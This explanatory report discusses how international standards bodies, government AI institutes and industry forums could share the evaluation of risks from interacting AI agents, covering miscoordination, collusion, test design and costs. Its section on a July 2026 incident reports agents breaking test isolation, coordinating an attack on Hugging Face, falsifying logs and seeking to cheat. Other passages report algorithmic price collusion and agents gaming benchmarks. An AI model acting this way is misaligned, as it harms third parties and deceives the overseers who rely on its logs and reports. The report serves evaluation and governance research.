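# Division of labour among international bodies for evaluating multi-agent AI risks

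## Interacting AI agents and the bodies that could evaluate them

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and plans again. A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not one organisation runs them all. Multi-agent risk arises from interactions between agents and may be absent when a tester examines each agent alone. Three kinds of international body could help evaluate it: standards bodies, which agree technical rules; a network of government AI institutes; and industry forums, in which companies agree on common practices. As of October 2026, these bodies appear to have no agreed division of labour.

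The repeated loop distinguishes an agent from a program that sends a model one question and prints the answer. Two agents form a system when one can affect the other through any channel, even a shared file. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines these systems by interaction rather than by the number of models. Two agents that run on the same model count as two participants if others can address them separately, while one agent that consults several models internally counts as one.

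Multi-agent systems are still uncommon in business. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Australian government funded but did not adopt as policy. They found that few firms connect agents to one another on purpose. Some end up in a multi-agent system anyway, when a customer's own agent contacts their service desk. Buying and selling is also close to involving agents on both sides. Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, though the suppliers still use people.

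In experiments, AI agents have already acted for both buyers and sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which employees' agents traded the employees' real belongings without a human in the inner loop. The more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated deals between consumers' and merchants' agents. They also found large gaps between models, and that some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms.

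### An order that both agents handle correctly

Reid and colleagues give an example of a misunderstanding between agents that requires neither bad intentions nor exotic technology. A buyer's agent at one company orders coffee from a supplier's agent at another. They exchange a form with three fields, which give the item as coffee, the delivery date as 03-07-2026 and the quantity as 18. The buyer's side takes this to mean 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier's side takes it to mean 18 crates on 3 July.

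Suppose each company tests its agent beforehand. The buyer's testers confirm that a request for 18 bags by 7 March produces a complete form that follows the buyer's conventions. The supplier's testers confirm that an incoming form produces the shipment that the supplier's conventions call for. Both agents pass, and neither company sees anything wrong in its records until the coffee fails to arrive in March.

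Within one company, the form is an effective safeguard. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a contractor asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as plain text. The booking agent fills in the missing details with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with empty boxes for the departure airport and cabin class would have made it request those details before booking. The coffee form fails, even with every box filled in, because two companies gave the same boxes different meanings. Neither company can fix that alone. They have to agree on a vocabulary or test the two agents together, and Reid and colleagues recommend both.

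People made this mistake with dates long before AI agents existed, but agents mainly reduce the chance of catching it. A clerk might query an order for 18 crates from a small café, whereas two agents can commit their companies before anyone has looked. Once the supplier has acted on the order, the buyer cannot reverse it without the supplier's cooperation or a legal dispute.

A failure among several agents need not come from their interaction. If the buyer's agent had entered 81 instead of 18, the supplier would have shipped the wrong amount, but testing the buyer's agent alone would have exposed the fault. Yang and colleagues warn that researchers can easily mistake the multi-agent setting for the cause of a failure. They recommend removing the interaction to see whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. In the coffee case, one could pair the buyer's agent with a supplier's agent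 that follows the same conventions. The order would then go through, which shows that the fault lies in the combination. This comparison does not work for failures such as collusion, which require more than one agent, so the tester has to keep the relation between the agents and vary something else.

### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

The classification used here comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

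Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. The coffee order is close to a pure case, since both companies want the delivery to succeed. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure with two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, that had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the researchers built in the clash on purpose, the results show how such a failure works but can't be used to estimate how often it would happen on a road.

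They use "conflict" to mean any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for another. The two coffee agents would be in conflict if they haggled so stubbornly that they lost a deal that would have benefited both companies. Their example is GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested in 2024 kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs. Newer models might do better, but the incentive to take too much would remain.

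Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as rival sellers keeping prices up. In 2017 German petrol stations began to adopt software that adjusts prices automatically. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis which found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with competition. Reid and colleagues, citing the version of that analysis published in 2024, put the rise at roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations. The programs had no channel for communicating with each other, so the evidence for collusion is an inference from prices. The software was also much simpler than today's agents, but the case comes from a real market.

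The petrol case also bears on who should test agents. A company usually suffers when its agent miscoordinates, so it has a reason to look for the fault. It has less reason to look for collusion, which usually benefits the company at its customers' expense.

Better models will not necessarily solve the problem either. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But conflict and collusion come from a tension between what the agents pursue and what people want from the group, so more capable agents may make the outcome worse.

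Seven risk factors can lead to these failures. They overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete:

- information asymmetries: one agent has knowledge that another lacks;
- network effects: a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures: training, competition and users' choices favour agents with undesirable behaviour;
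- destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to one another in feedback loops;
- commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or use commitments to threaten;
- emergent agency: a collection of agents has goals or abilities that none of its members has;
- multi-agent security: connections between agents open new routes for attack.

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary of the same work by the charity that published it, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Some evidence from live systems has appeared since, mainly on security. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts within 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The count does not show how many attempts succeeded. For most of the other factors, the evidence is still simulation or analogy with older software.

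### Testing one agent and testing a group

An agentic evaluation tests how one agent carries out tasks with tools, such as whether the buyer's agent fills in the order form. In a well-known example, the American research organisation METR measures the longest software tasks that AI agents can complete reliably, judging length by the time a human professional needs. A multi-agent evaluation tests how a group of agents behaves when they interact, such as whether the right coffee arrives on the right day when the buyer's agent is connected to the supplier's agent.

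The two terms sound alike, so people can easily mistake work on one for work on the other. A laboratory may have an excellent programme for testing its agents and still know nothing about how they behave with a competitor's. Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will interact once in use. Reid and colleagues point out that individually safe agents do not necessarily form a safe system. They propose letting the agents interact over many rounds in a closed-off setting that resembles the real one.

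Who can run the test depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can assemble and test the whole system, though this takes resources. Where several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under common rules, such as an online marketplace, no participant can test the whole system alone, because it cannot inspect the others' agents or copy them into its own laboratory. Reid and colleagues call this the "joint evaluation gap". On the open internet, there may be no common rules and nobody with the standing to bring the parties together.

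A company in the second or third situation can build imitation counterparties to test its agent against. This is far better than nothing, but the result depends on the company's guesses about how other people's agents work. In the coffee case, the buyer's testers would probably have built an imitation supplier that wrote dates the way they themselves did. If the shared environment has an operator, the operator can require joint tests as a condition of entry. If there is no operator and the companies are in different countries, an outside body would have to set the terms for joint tests.

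### The bodies that could share the work

Standards bodies develop and publish technical standards through a formal procedure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards organisations, one for each country, works on AI jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). CEN and CENELEC do similar work in Europe. Committees of experts from companies, universities and governments draft the standards. Reid and colleagues list two ISO/IEC standards among the frameworks for assessing agent systems. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 covers AI risk management. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory.

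Governments cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are public institutes and offices that study and test advanced AI, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. The Network issues shared findings on how to test AI, some from exercises its members run jointly. It cannot give companies orders, and any legal powers its members have come from their own governments.

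Industry forums are membership organisations through which companies agree on practices, tools or benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum brings together developers of the most capable AI models. MLCommons has a broader membership, with academic researchers as well as companies, and is best known for its benchmarks. Forums publish technical reports, test sets and recommended practices. Members follow these because they have agreed to or because customers expect it, but companies outside the forum are not bound by them.

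Regulators are the main users of this work. Within their own jurisdiction, they can make a voluntary test mandatory, accept a standard as evidence that a company has met the law, or penalise companies that break it. Third-party evaluators, such as METR, test AI systems they did not build, and they supply methods, staff and results. They can examine a company's agent only as far as the company allows, and a multi-agent evaluation may need the consent of several companies.

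The coffee order illustrates the jobs that need to be assigned. Someone has to define what a delivery date means on both sides of a border. Someone also has to build a test environment that two competing companies will trust, get both agents into it, and run the exchange often enough to tell a pattern from an accident. The results then have to reach people who can act on them, including some in countries that took no part in the test. If all the bodies keep testing agents one at a time, the order will still go wrong even though the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent pass every test.

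In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called for shared terminology and for tests of how agents behave when they interact with other systems. The foundation's follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet*, covers which actors are best placed for each task and how to coordinate them. For the three kinds of body described here, the questions are which parts of the work each can do well and what would remain undone if each did only what it does now.

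## How an evaluation of interacting agents works

Testing a single agent already takes a lot of work. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh (2026) asks for tasks that reflect expert knowledge, reliable scoring, and a check that the results support the claims people base on them.

An evaluation of interacting agents needs all of that, and the tester also has to decide which agents interact, what they can exchange and what counts as a good outcome for the group. The work has six steps: choose a risk, build the test environment, pick the agents and their counterparts, run the interaction many times, score the result, and judge how far the result applies to real use. These steps reflect how researchers design such experiments and are not an official procedure.

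### Choosing the risk

A tester examining one agent can start from a task and check whether the agent completes it. With several agents, success at the task may itself be the problem, as when two sellers' agents do their jobs well by keeping prices high. The tester therefore has to start from a possible failure and work out what the group would do without it. For collusion, the tester calculates a competitive price. For conflict, the tester finds the best result the agents could have reached together, and for the coffee order, what each company believed it had agreed to.

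International guidance on this is recent. Singapore hosted a scientific meeting on AI safety in May 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports the outcome, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on managing the risks of agents includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles, meaning a system's ability to withstand failures caused by interaction, such as feedback loops or an error that spreads from agent to agent.

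Under the principle, developers of agents should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information. They should also work out beforehand how errors could spread or build up, and which shared components could make many agents fail at once. Deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, should test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if each agent has passed its safety evaluation. Developers and deployers share responsibility for testing across deployments that use the same models, tools or infrastructure.

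This describes what a deployer should look for but does not specify how many runs to do, how to choose counterparts or what result counts as a pass. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that work on multi-agent systems is less mature than some of the other practices they describe. The shared duty is also the hardest to carry out, because no company can test deployments that belong to others, and the principle does not name an organisation to do so.

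### Building the test environment

Evaluating a single agent requires a task, tools and a closed-off setting. Evaluating a group also requires channels of communication, rules about who can see what, and a shared state that changes when any agent acts. A test of the coffee order would have to simulate the form, the supplier's stock, both companies' records and the months between order and delivery. If the simulation ended when the supplier accepted the order, it would miss the failure.

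*Emergence World* (2026) describes an elaborate setting of this kind. The platform's designers ran five simulated worlds with ten agents in each. Every world had the same 40 or so locations, weather, news and catalogue of more than 120 tools. Agents started with identical resources and no memories. In four worlds, a single model ran all ten agents, with a different model in each world. The fifth world mixed the four models. With everything else constant, the designers could look for differences that came from the models or from mixing them.

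The environment has to record what each agent saw as well as what it did. *Transect* (2026) points out that without a full record, a tester can struggle to tell whether a result reflects the ability under test or a quirk of the setup. This is harder with more agents, because the tester also chooses how they delegate and coordinate. For example, if a program that passes messages between the coffee buyer's agent and the supplier's also corrects the dates, the order would go through and the tester would wrongly credit the agents.

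Building environments by hand is slow, so testers have begun to use AI to build them too. Casper and Mindermann describe Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one agent constructs and runs test situations for a model. Other models score the transcripts and pass the most worrying ones to people.

### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

If a test requires agents to work alone, the environment has to keep them apart. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and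 datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR.

The agents behaved as a group in a fairly strong sense. They divided up work, and one agent issued about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Some risked their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the others. Together they reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues judged none of them could have reached alone. This is close to what Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency, one of the risk factors for which most earlier evidence came from simulation.

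A single-agent evaluation can become a multi-agent system without anyone intending it, as happened when OpenAI ran the agents in parallel on shared infrastructure. Testers should therefore try to break the separation between agents before the real run. It also helps to check that every task has a solution, because many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had a task that was accidentally impossible.

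The tester needs to count contacts between agents as well as watch each one separately, and needs a rule for stopping the whole group when the count rises unexpectedly. Casper and Mindermann cite a recommendation from OWASP, an organisation that works on software security, to set limits in advance on how far a failure may spread, in testing as well as in use. The log of events also needs protection. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the log. A second log that the agents cannot reach would let a tester notice this.

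The investigation's evidence is limited. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and a small part of the investigated agents' activity was missing from the data. Some 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands joined in, but it is unclear how many had the opportunity, so the incident doesn't show how often agents joined in when they could. All of the agents were OpenAI's, so the case is weak evidence of whether agents from rival companies would organise themselves in the same way.

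### Choosing the agents and their counterparts

When a company tests one agent, it knows which agent to test. The result of a group test applies to a particular combination of agents, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of agents.

If there are *m* kinds of agent that meet in groups of *k*, and a group may contain several agents of the same kind, the number of different groupings is C(*m* + *k* − 1, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Ten kinds in groups of four give C(13, 4), which is (13 × 12 × 11 × 10) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or 715. Testing every grouping once would take 715 tests, compared with ten to test each kind alone.

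Suppose that five jurisdictions have two kinds each, and that each tests only its own. Two kinds can form five groupings of four: all of the first kind, three and one, two and two, one and three, or all of the second. Together, the five jurisdictions test 25 of the 715 possible groupings, or 3.5%. Sorting the groupings by how many different kinds they contain shows which ones go untested.

| Different kinds in the group | Possible groupings | Covered by five separate programmes |
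|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 10 |
| Two | 135 | 15 |
| Three | 360 | 0 |
| Four | 210 | 0 |
| Total | 715 | 25 |

The separate programmes cover every group made up of one kind of agent, but no group with three or more kinds. If agents met only in pairs, the programmes would cover 15 of 55 groupings, or 27%, so the share covered falls as groups get larger. Joint tests, which some members of the Network already run for other purposes, are one way to cover the missing groupings.

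The count is crude. It is too low because it ignores roles, such as which agent buys the coffee and which sells it. If the four roles in a group are all different, ten kinds of agent can fill them in 10⁴, or 10,000, ways. It also ignores who can contact whom, the agents' instructions and tools, and the version of each model. But the count is also too high, because it treats all groupings as equally likely, dangerous and informative. Many groupings will never occur in practice, and some will behave like others that the tester has already tried.

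Experiments on pricing suggest that a tester can't assume which groups of agents will behave alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of language-model agents set prices in a simulated market. Two similar agents that both gave weight to future profits kept prices above the competitive level. Differences between the agents generally weakened this effect, but when they differed only in model size, the larger one sometimes set a high price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) likewise reports that mixing different models in a market does not reliably disrupt collusion. A regulator who tested only pairs of identical agents could therefore miss collusion in mixed pairs.

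Evaluators can keep the load manageable by sampling, for example by testing the groupings most likely to occur. Suppose five of the ten kinds make up 90% of the agents in use and groups form at random. Those five kinds can form only 70 groupings, about a tenth of the total, but those groupings would account for 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of encounters. Groups probably won't form at random, though. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a finding by Papachristou and Yuan that language models forming networks tend to link to models like themselves. Data on which agents actually meet would therefore be a better guide than market shares.

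Choosing groupings by likelihood alone would neglect rare ones that could do great damage, such as agents that control parts of a power grid. A tester can also sample by risk, giving more tests to groups that handle large sums or essential services. Both methods rely on guesses, so it makes sense to keep part of the budget for groupings picked at random. A tester could also choose groups so that every pair of agent kinds is tested together at least once. For ten kinds, this would take about ten well-chosen groups of four. These tests would expose many failures that depend on two kinds of agent, but could easily miss those that need three.

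A more ambitious way to save effort would be to predict a group's behaviour from measurements of its members. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this for errors that spread through messages. They measured how agents respond to faulty input and combined the measurements in a model of the whole system. The experiments covered three base models, six ways of organising the agents and ten settings with questions on knowledge and reasoning. The method's average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean that it put the test conditions in exactly the right order. A direct statistical prediction scored 0.47.

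That result is encouraging for anyone with 715 groupings to assess, but the three base models all belong to the Qwen family, and the agents were cooperating on questions with known answers. It does not show that the method would predict collusion or conflict, where an agent's response depends on its goals and its predictions of what the others will do.

### Running repeated trials, and what they cost

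A single agent can succeed at a task one day and fail the next, so even single-agent tests need repetition. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a test on which performance falls from 60% on a single run to 25% when evaluators require success in all eight runs. Groups of agents vary more, because one agent's unusual remark changes what the next agent reads, and the difference can grow from there. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, says that moving from a model to a system to a group of agents adds "a lot more sources of variance".

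The tester also has to count repetitions differently, because one run of a group is one observation, however many agents take part. *Emergence World* had 50 agents but only five worlds, each with a different choice of model, so a bad outcome in one world could be due to the model or to chance. Its designers say they meant the study to demonstrate the platform, not to rank the models.

*Hallucination Cascade* (2026), which has a more robust design, examines how false statements travel along a chain of agents. Each agent received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, then split each answer into separate claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1 for false content. In further tests, they planted a falsehood so that they knew where the error began and could see whether later agents repeated or corrected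 it.

The 500 chains produced 1,250 scored answers, but answers within a chain are not independent, since the third agent's answer depends on the first two. A tester who treated them as independent would overstate the precision of the results. The basic design also passes information in only one direction. In the coffee order, the supplier's agent could ask the buyer's agent what it meant by 03-07-2026, but a chain does not allow that question.

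Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. If a failure occurs in 1% of exchanges, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing all 715 groupings would take about 214,500 runs.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a public comparison of agents tested individually, reports 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a trial. If each agent in a group of four cost the same, a single run would cost about $7.40. Eight runs of every grouping would then cost roughly $42,000, and 300 runs of every grouping would cost roughly $1.6 million.

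These sums are illustrative and probably too low for long interactions, in which every agent has to read what the others write. Costs also vary enormously around the average. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of running one advanced agent on a single benchmark, GAIA, at up to $2,829. Engineers' time is an additional cost.

The cost of an evaluation also depends on which models act as the other agents. Kapoor and colleagues record that in September 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens (fragments of text) it read, compared with $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A tester can save a lot by using cheap models as the other agents, but the results would then apply to encounters with cheap models.

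Credible tests have become more expensive since 2025, mainly because evaluators are attempting harder tasks and running more repetitions. By April 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 26,597 trials, and its operators had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that eight repetitions would raise the cost from the original $40,000 to about $320,000. In October 2026 Chen, Rabanser and colleagues summarised *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, a review led from Princeton University, and reported that evaluating several agents on ExploitBench, a newer benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits.

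Analysis can cost more than the test. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate one incident. These figures come from different kinds of work, so they don't yield an annual rate of increase. Running a smaller sample of tasks, the usual way to reduce costs, also helps less than it once did. Evaluators can shrink some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking of models, but the saving for agent benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

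### Scoring the group as well as each agent

A test of one agent needs only that agent's score, but a test of interacting agents also needs a score for the group, because an agent can raise its own score while lowering the group's. For example, four agents might each have $10 that they can put into a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all four. If they all contribute, each ends up with $20, for a total of $80. If one holds back, it gets $25 and the others get $15 each. That agent has the best individual score, but the group's total falls to $70. If all four hold back, each keeps $10 and the total is $40.

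*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) used three games of this general type. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in groups that reached hundreds of agents. They conclude that a model can rank highly on standard tests and still produce strategies that undermine cooperation when many such agents interact. When agents copied whichever strategies earned the most, large groups tended to drift towards poor results for everyone.

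In these games, agents had two choices, followed fixed strategies and did not know whom they were playing against. Researchers could therefore inspect every strategy and run very large groups, but the games left out reputation and negotiation. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can remember who let them down, which might make cooperation easier than in the experiment and, among competing sellers, collusion too.

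For collusion, economists can measure how far sellers have moved from competition towards acting as a single company:

collusion index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what the sellers earn when each sets the best price for itself, given the others' prices. Monopoly profit is the most they could earn together if one owner set all the prices. Suppose competitive profit is 10, monopoly profit is 20, and the agents earn 16. The index is then (16 − 10) / (20 − 10), or 0.6, which means the agents have captured 60% of the extra profit that perfect coordination would bring. An index of 0 means competition, 1 means a perfect cartel, and a price war can push the index below 0.

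The index is only as accurate as its two benchmarks. If the competitive profit were really 12, the same observed profit of 16 would give an index of 0.5. Testers know both benchmarks in a simulation because they wrote the rules for costs and demand, but they have to estimate them in a real market, where sellers have reason to dispute the estimates.

The index can also understate the harm to customers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which some agents charged even more than a monopolist would. Such overpricing leaves buyers worse off, but it also reduces the sellers' profit, which lowers the index. Testers should therefore report prices alongside profits.

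A high index also doesn't show how the agents reached it. An agent that simply sets bad prices might look like a colluder. Testers can learn more by changing the agents' instructions while keeping the market the same. *Who Leads and Who Collects* credits Fish and colleagues (2024) with showing that pricing agents can quickly reach high prices without communicating and without instructions to coordinate. It also notes that seemingly harmless wording changes affected the result. In the experiments in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, one set of instructions emphasised long-term profit, and another mentioned that lower prices could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher ones.

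The effect of telling agents not to collude is less settled. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a simple instruction of this kind brought prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of supplying the product and below the competitive benchmark. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes another study in which a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion, while an enforcement mechanism did. A company could therefore pass a test because of one sentence in its agents' instructions and later remove it. The test report has to include the exact instructions, and ideally results for several versions of them.

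Evaluators also need to check scores against the agents' logs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass or fail can reflect a shortcut and conceal dangerous actions along the way. In logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also found a data leak in the software around one agent, which invalidated its results after the team had paid for the runs.

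Chen and colleagues likewise ask evaluators to examine the whole course of an agent's work. They add that the AI tools evaluators use to read the logs must be evaluated too. When testing a group of agents, evaluators also have to line up several logs in time and follow a message from the agent that sent it to the agent that acted on it. In the coffee order, the fault is visible only when someone reads the two companies' logs side by side.

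### Judging how far the result carries over

Even when a test involves only one agent, its results often don't carry over to other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the specific settings of a test. An agent that does well alone may not help the people who use it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a randomised trial by METR in which software developers, contrary to expectations, took longer with AI tools than without them.

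Chen and colleagues ask evaluators to study what agents can do, how they interact with people, and how they affect institutions. A result at one of these levels does not guarantee a result at another. They also recommend tests in open-ended real settings and more use of data from agents at work. If evaluators using different methods reach the same answer, confidence in it should rise, though comparing results between laboratories is also difficult. Their summary mentions groups of agents only briefly, as one reason good measures are hard to design, but the advice applies well to groups because moving from one agent to several is another change of level.

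Testers evaluating a group must also consider whether the other agents will stay the same. The coffee buyer controls when it updates its own agent, but it may not learn when the supplier updates. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced the model behind a service without notice. If each of four agents independently has a 10% chance of changing in any month, the chance that all four are still the same after three months is 0.9¹², or about 28%. An evaluation of a group therefore needs an expiry date or a rule requiring a new test after any significant change to a member.

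A careful tester will also claim only what the evidence supports. Three hundred successful orders could show that two particular versions of the agents, with one form and one set of instructions, rarely confuse a date, but not that buyers' and suppliers' agents in general can trade safely. To support a broader claim, the tester could change one condition at a time, for instance by adding a second supplier, a delayed reply or an agent that lies. If the failure rate hardly changes, the result is more likely to hold in other conditions.

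Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well such tests and simulations match real deployments. For the coffee order, such a study would compare the failure rate in the simulation with the rate among real orders. The supplier holds half of the records of those orders.

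## Proposals for deciding which body does which part

In the coffee order example, neither company has to give its records to a tester. Most work on interacting agents faces the same difficulty, because one company has the models, another has the logs, and the people who know how to design a good test often have neither. A government could compel some of them to cooperate, but only within its own borders.

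Researchers have proposed several ways to divide evaluation work, mostly for tests of single AI systems. The memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest set of criteria. No government or international body appears to have adopted any of these proposals for evaluating multi-agent risks.

### What makes a body suitable

Which bodies can carry out evaluations usually depends on access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that evaluations need data, logs and access to models, and that the leading AI developers hold most of these. Companies that only use AI need tests in their own setting but rarely get the developer's information. Industry forums are better placed than other international bodies to get access to models, because their members own the models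 and could agree to lend them. But in the coffee order, the buyer and the supplier hold the deployment logs, and none of the three kinds of international body routinely receives such logs. The operator of an online marketplace is better placed to get them, because the agents' messages pass through its systems.

Expertise is spread more widely. Developers know most about how their own agents work. The members of the Network know a good deal about designing tests, which *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes as the core activity of the first government institutes. A standards committee can recruit people from the coffee trade who have a different sort of knowledge, such as what a delivery date means on an order form. Thurnherr and colleagues add that public and private bodies can build up expertise over time if they have the money, so a current lack of expertise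 is a weak reason to exclude a body permanently.

One argument for giving evaluations to government institutes is their independence from developers. A company benefits from good results for its own product, and so does an outside evaluator that hopes to be hired again. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine evaluation regimes in other industries. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, the comparison shows that public bodies, or private ones they appoint, tend to do more of the testing and judging where risks are high and information is sensitive. It also suggests that too much public involvement can make a regime less efficient.

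When a test involves agents from several countries, independence from the developer may not be enough to make an evaluator impartial. Suppose a national institute tests a domestic company's agent by having it negotiate a deal with a foreign rival's agent, and the deal goes wrong. Even if the institute has no ties to the company, it may have a reason to blame the foreign agent. Both countries would find the conclusions of a joint team more convincing.

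None of the three kinds of international body has legal authority over companies. National regulators do, and they could require a developer to open its model to an institute or a named outside evaluator. An international arrangement therefore has to rely on regulators in each country to use this power. A regulator in the buyer's country can't make the supplier's developer cooperate if that developer does no business there.

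Standards bodies have the best claim to legitimacy across countries, because national members take part through a formal procedure. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that a globally diverse set of evaluators is more likely to become a common source of information. They also expect researchers in other countries to avoid a body built around one country's priorities. An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions*, suggests starting from existing intergovernmental agreements, namely the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. New versions would still need principles for multi-agent systems.

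If speed matters most, companies and their forums are the natural choice. Thurnherr and colleagues would assign a test to the quickest actor when harm could come soon and no adequate test exists. They expect standards to take a long time. Speed is especially valuable when testing groups of agents, because an update to any one agent can make the result out of date. But a slower body can handle the parts of the work that change slowly, such as defining a date field, whose meaning should not need revising with every new model.

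Cost is another reason to give the work to companies, which already have staff, models and computing power. Thurnherr and colleagues rate tests that companies write themselves as cost-effective, and tests that institutes write alone as expensive. But they separate who pays from who does the work. Developers gain the most from advanced AI, so there is a case for making them bear most of the cost, but letting them run and interpret the tests brings back the conflict of interest. A standards body spends relatively little because it writes the procedure and leaves others to carry it out.

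Companies do best on access, speed and cost, and worst on independence. Whoever divides the work has to decide which of these criteria matters most for each task.

### Sorting the capable from the suitable

Thurnherr and colleagues decide who should write a given test in two steps. They first ask which actors are capable of writing it, which depends on skills, money, access to the model and, for some risks, clearance to see classified information. They then look for the most suitable of these actors, based on how quickly each could produce a working test and how independent it is. If an actor's interests differ from the public's, its suitability also depends on whether a public body could tell that its test was bad. The paper's abstract mentions nine criteria, but the text sets out eight.

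There are four options for who writes a test. A government institute can write it alone or jointly with experts under contract. An institute or a company can fund an outside organisation to write it independently. The developer can also write it, either voluntarily or because a regulator requires it.

Two of their examples concern biological weapons, but they assign the work to different bodies. The first is a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced weapon. They assign it to government institutes because it may need classified information and deep access to the model. The second is a test of how much a model helps people who use only unclassified information. For this they would fund several outside organisations and perhaps also require companies to write tests that others can verify. The risk is much the same in both, so assigning all of "biological risk" to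 one body makes little sense. The same is probably true of collusion or conflict between agents.

The procedure's worked examples all concern a single model, but it is easy to try on a group. In the coffee order example, the harm falls mainly on the two companies, nothing is classified, and anyone with both logs can check the result, so the companies could write the test themselves. In a test for collusion between sellers' agents, the sellers profit from the failure at their customers' expense, so an institute or a publicly funded outside evaluator would be more suitable.

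The problem arises in the search for capable actors, before any choice between them. A collusion test needs agents from several competing sellers, and no single actor has access to all of them, so no actor qualifies as capable.

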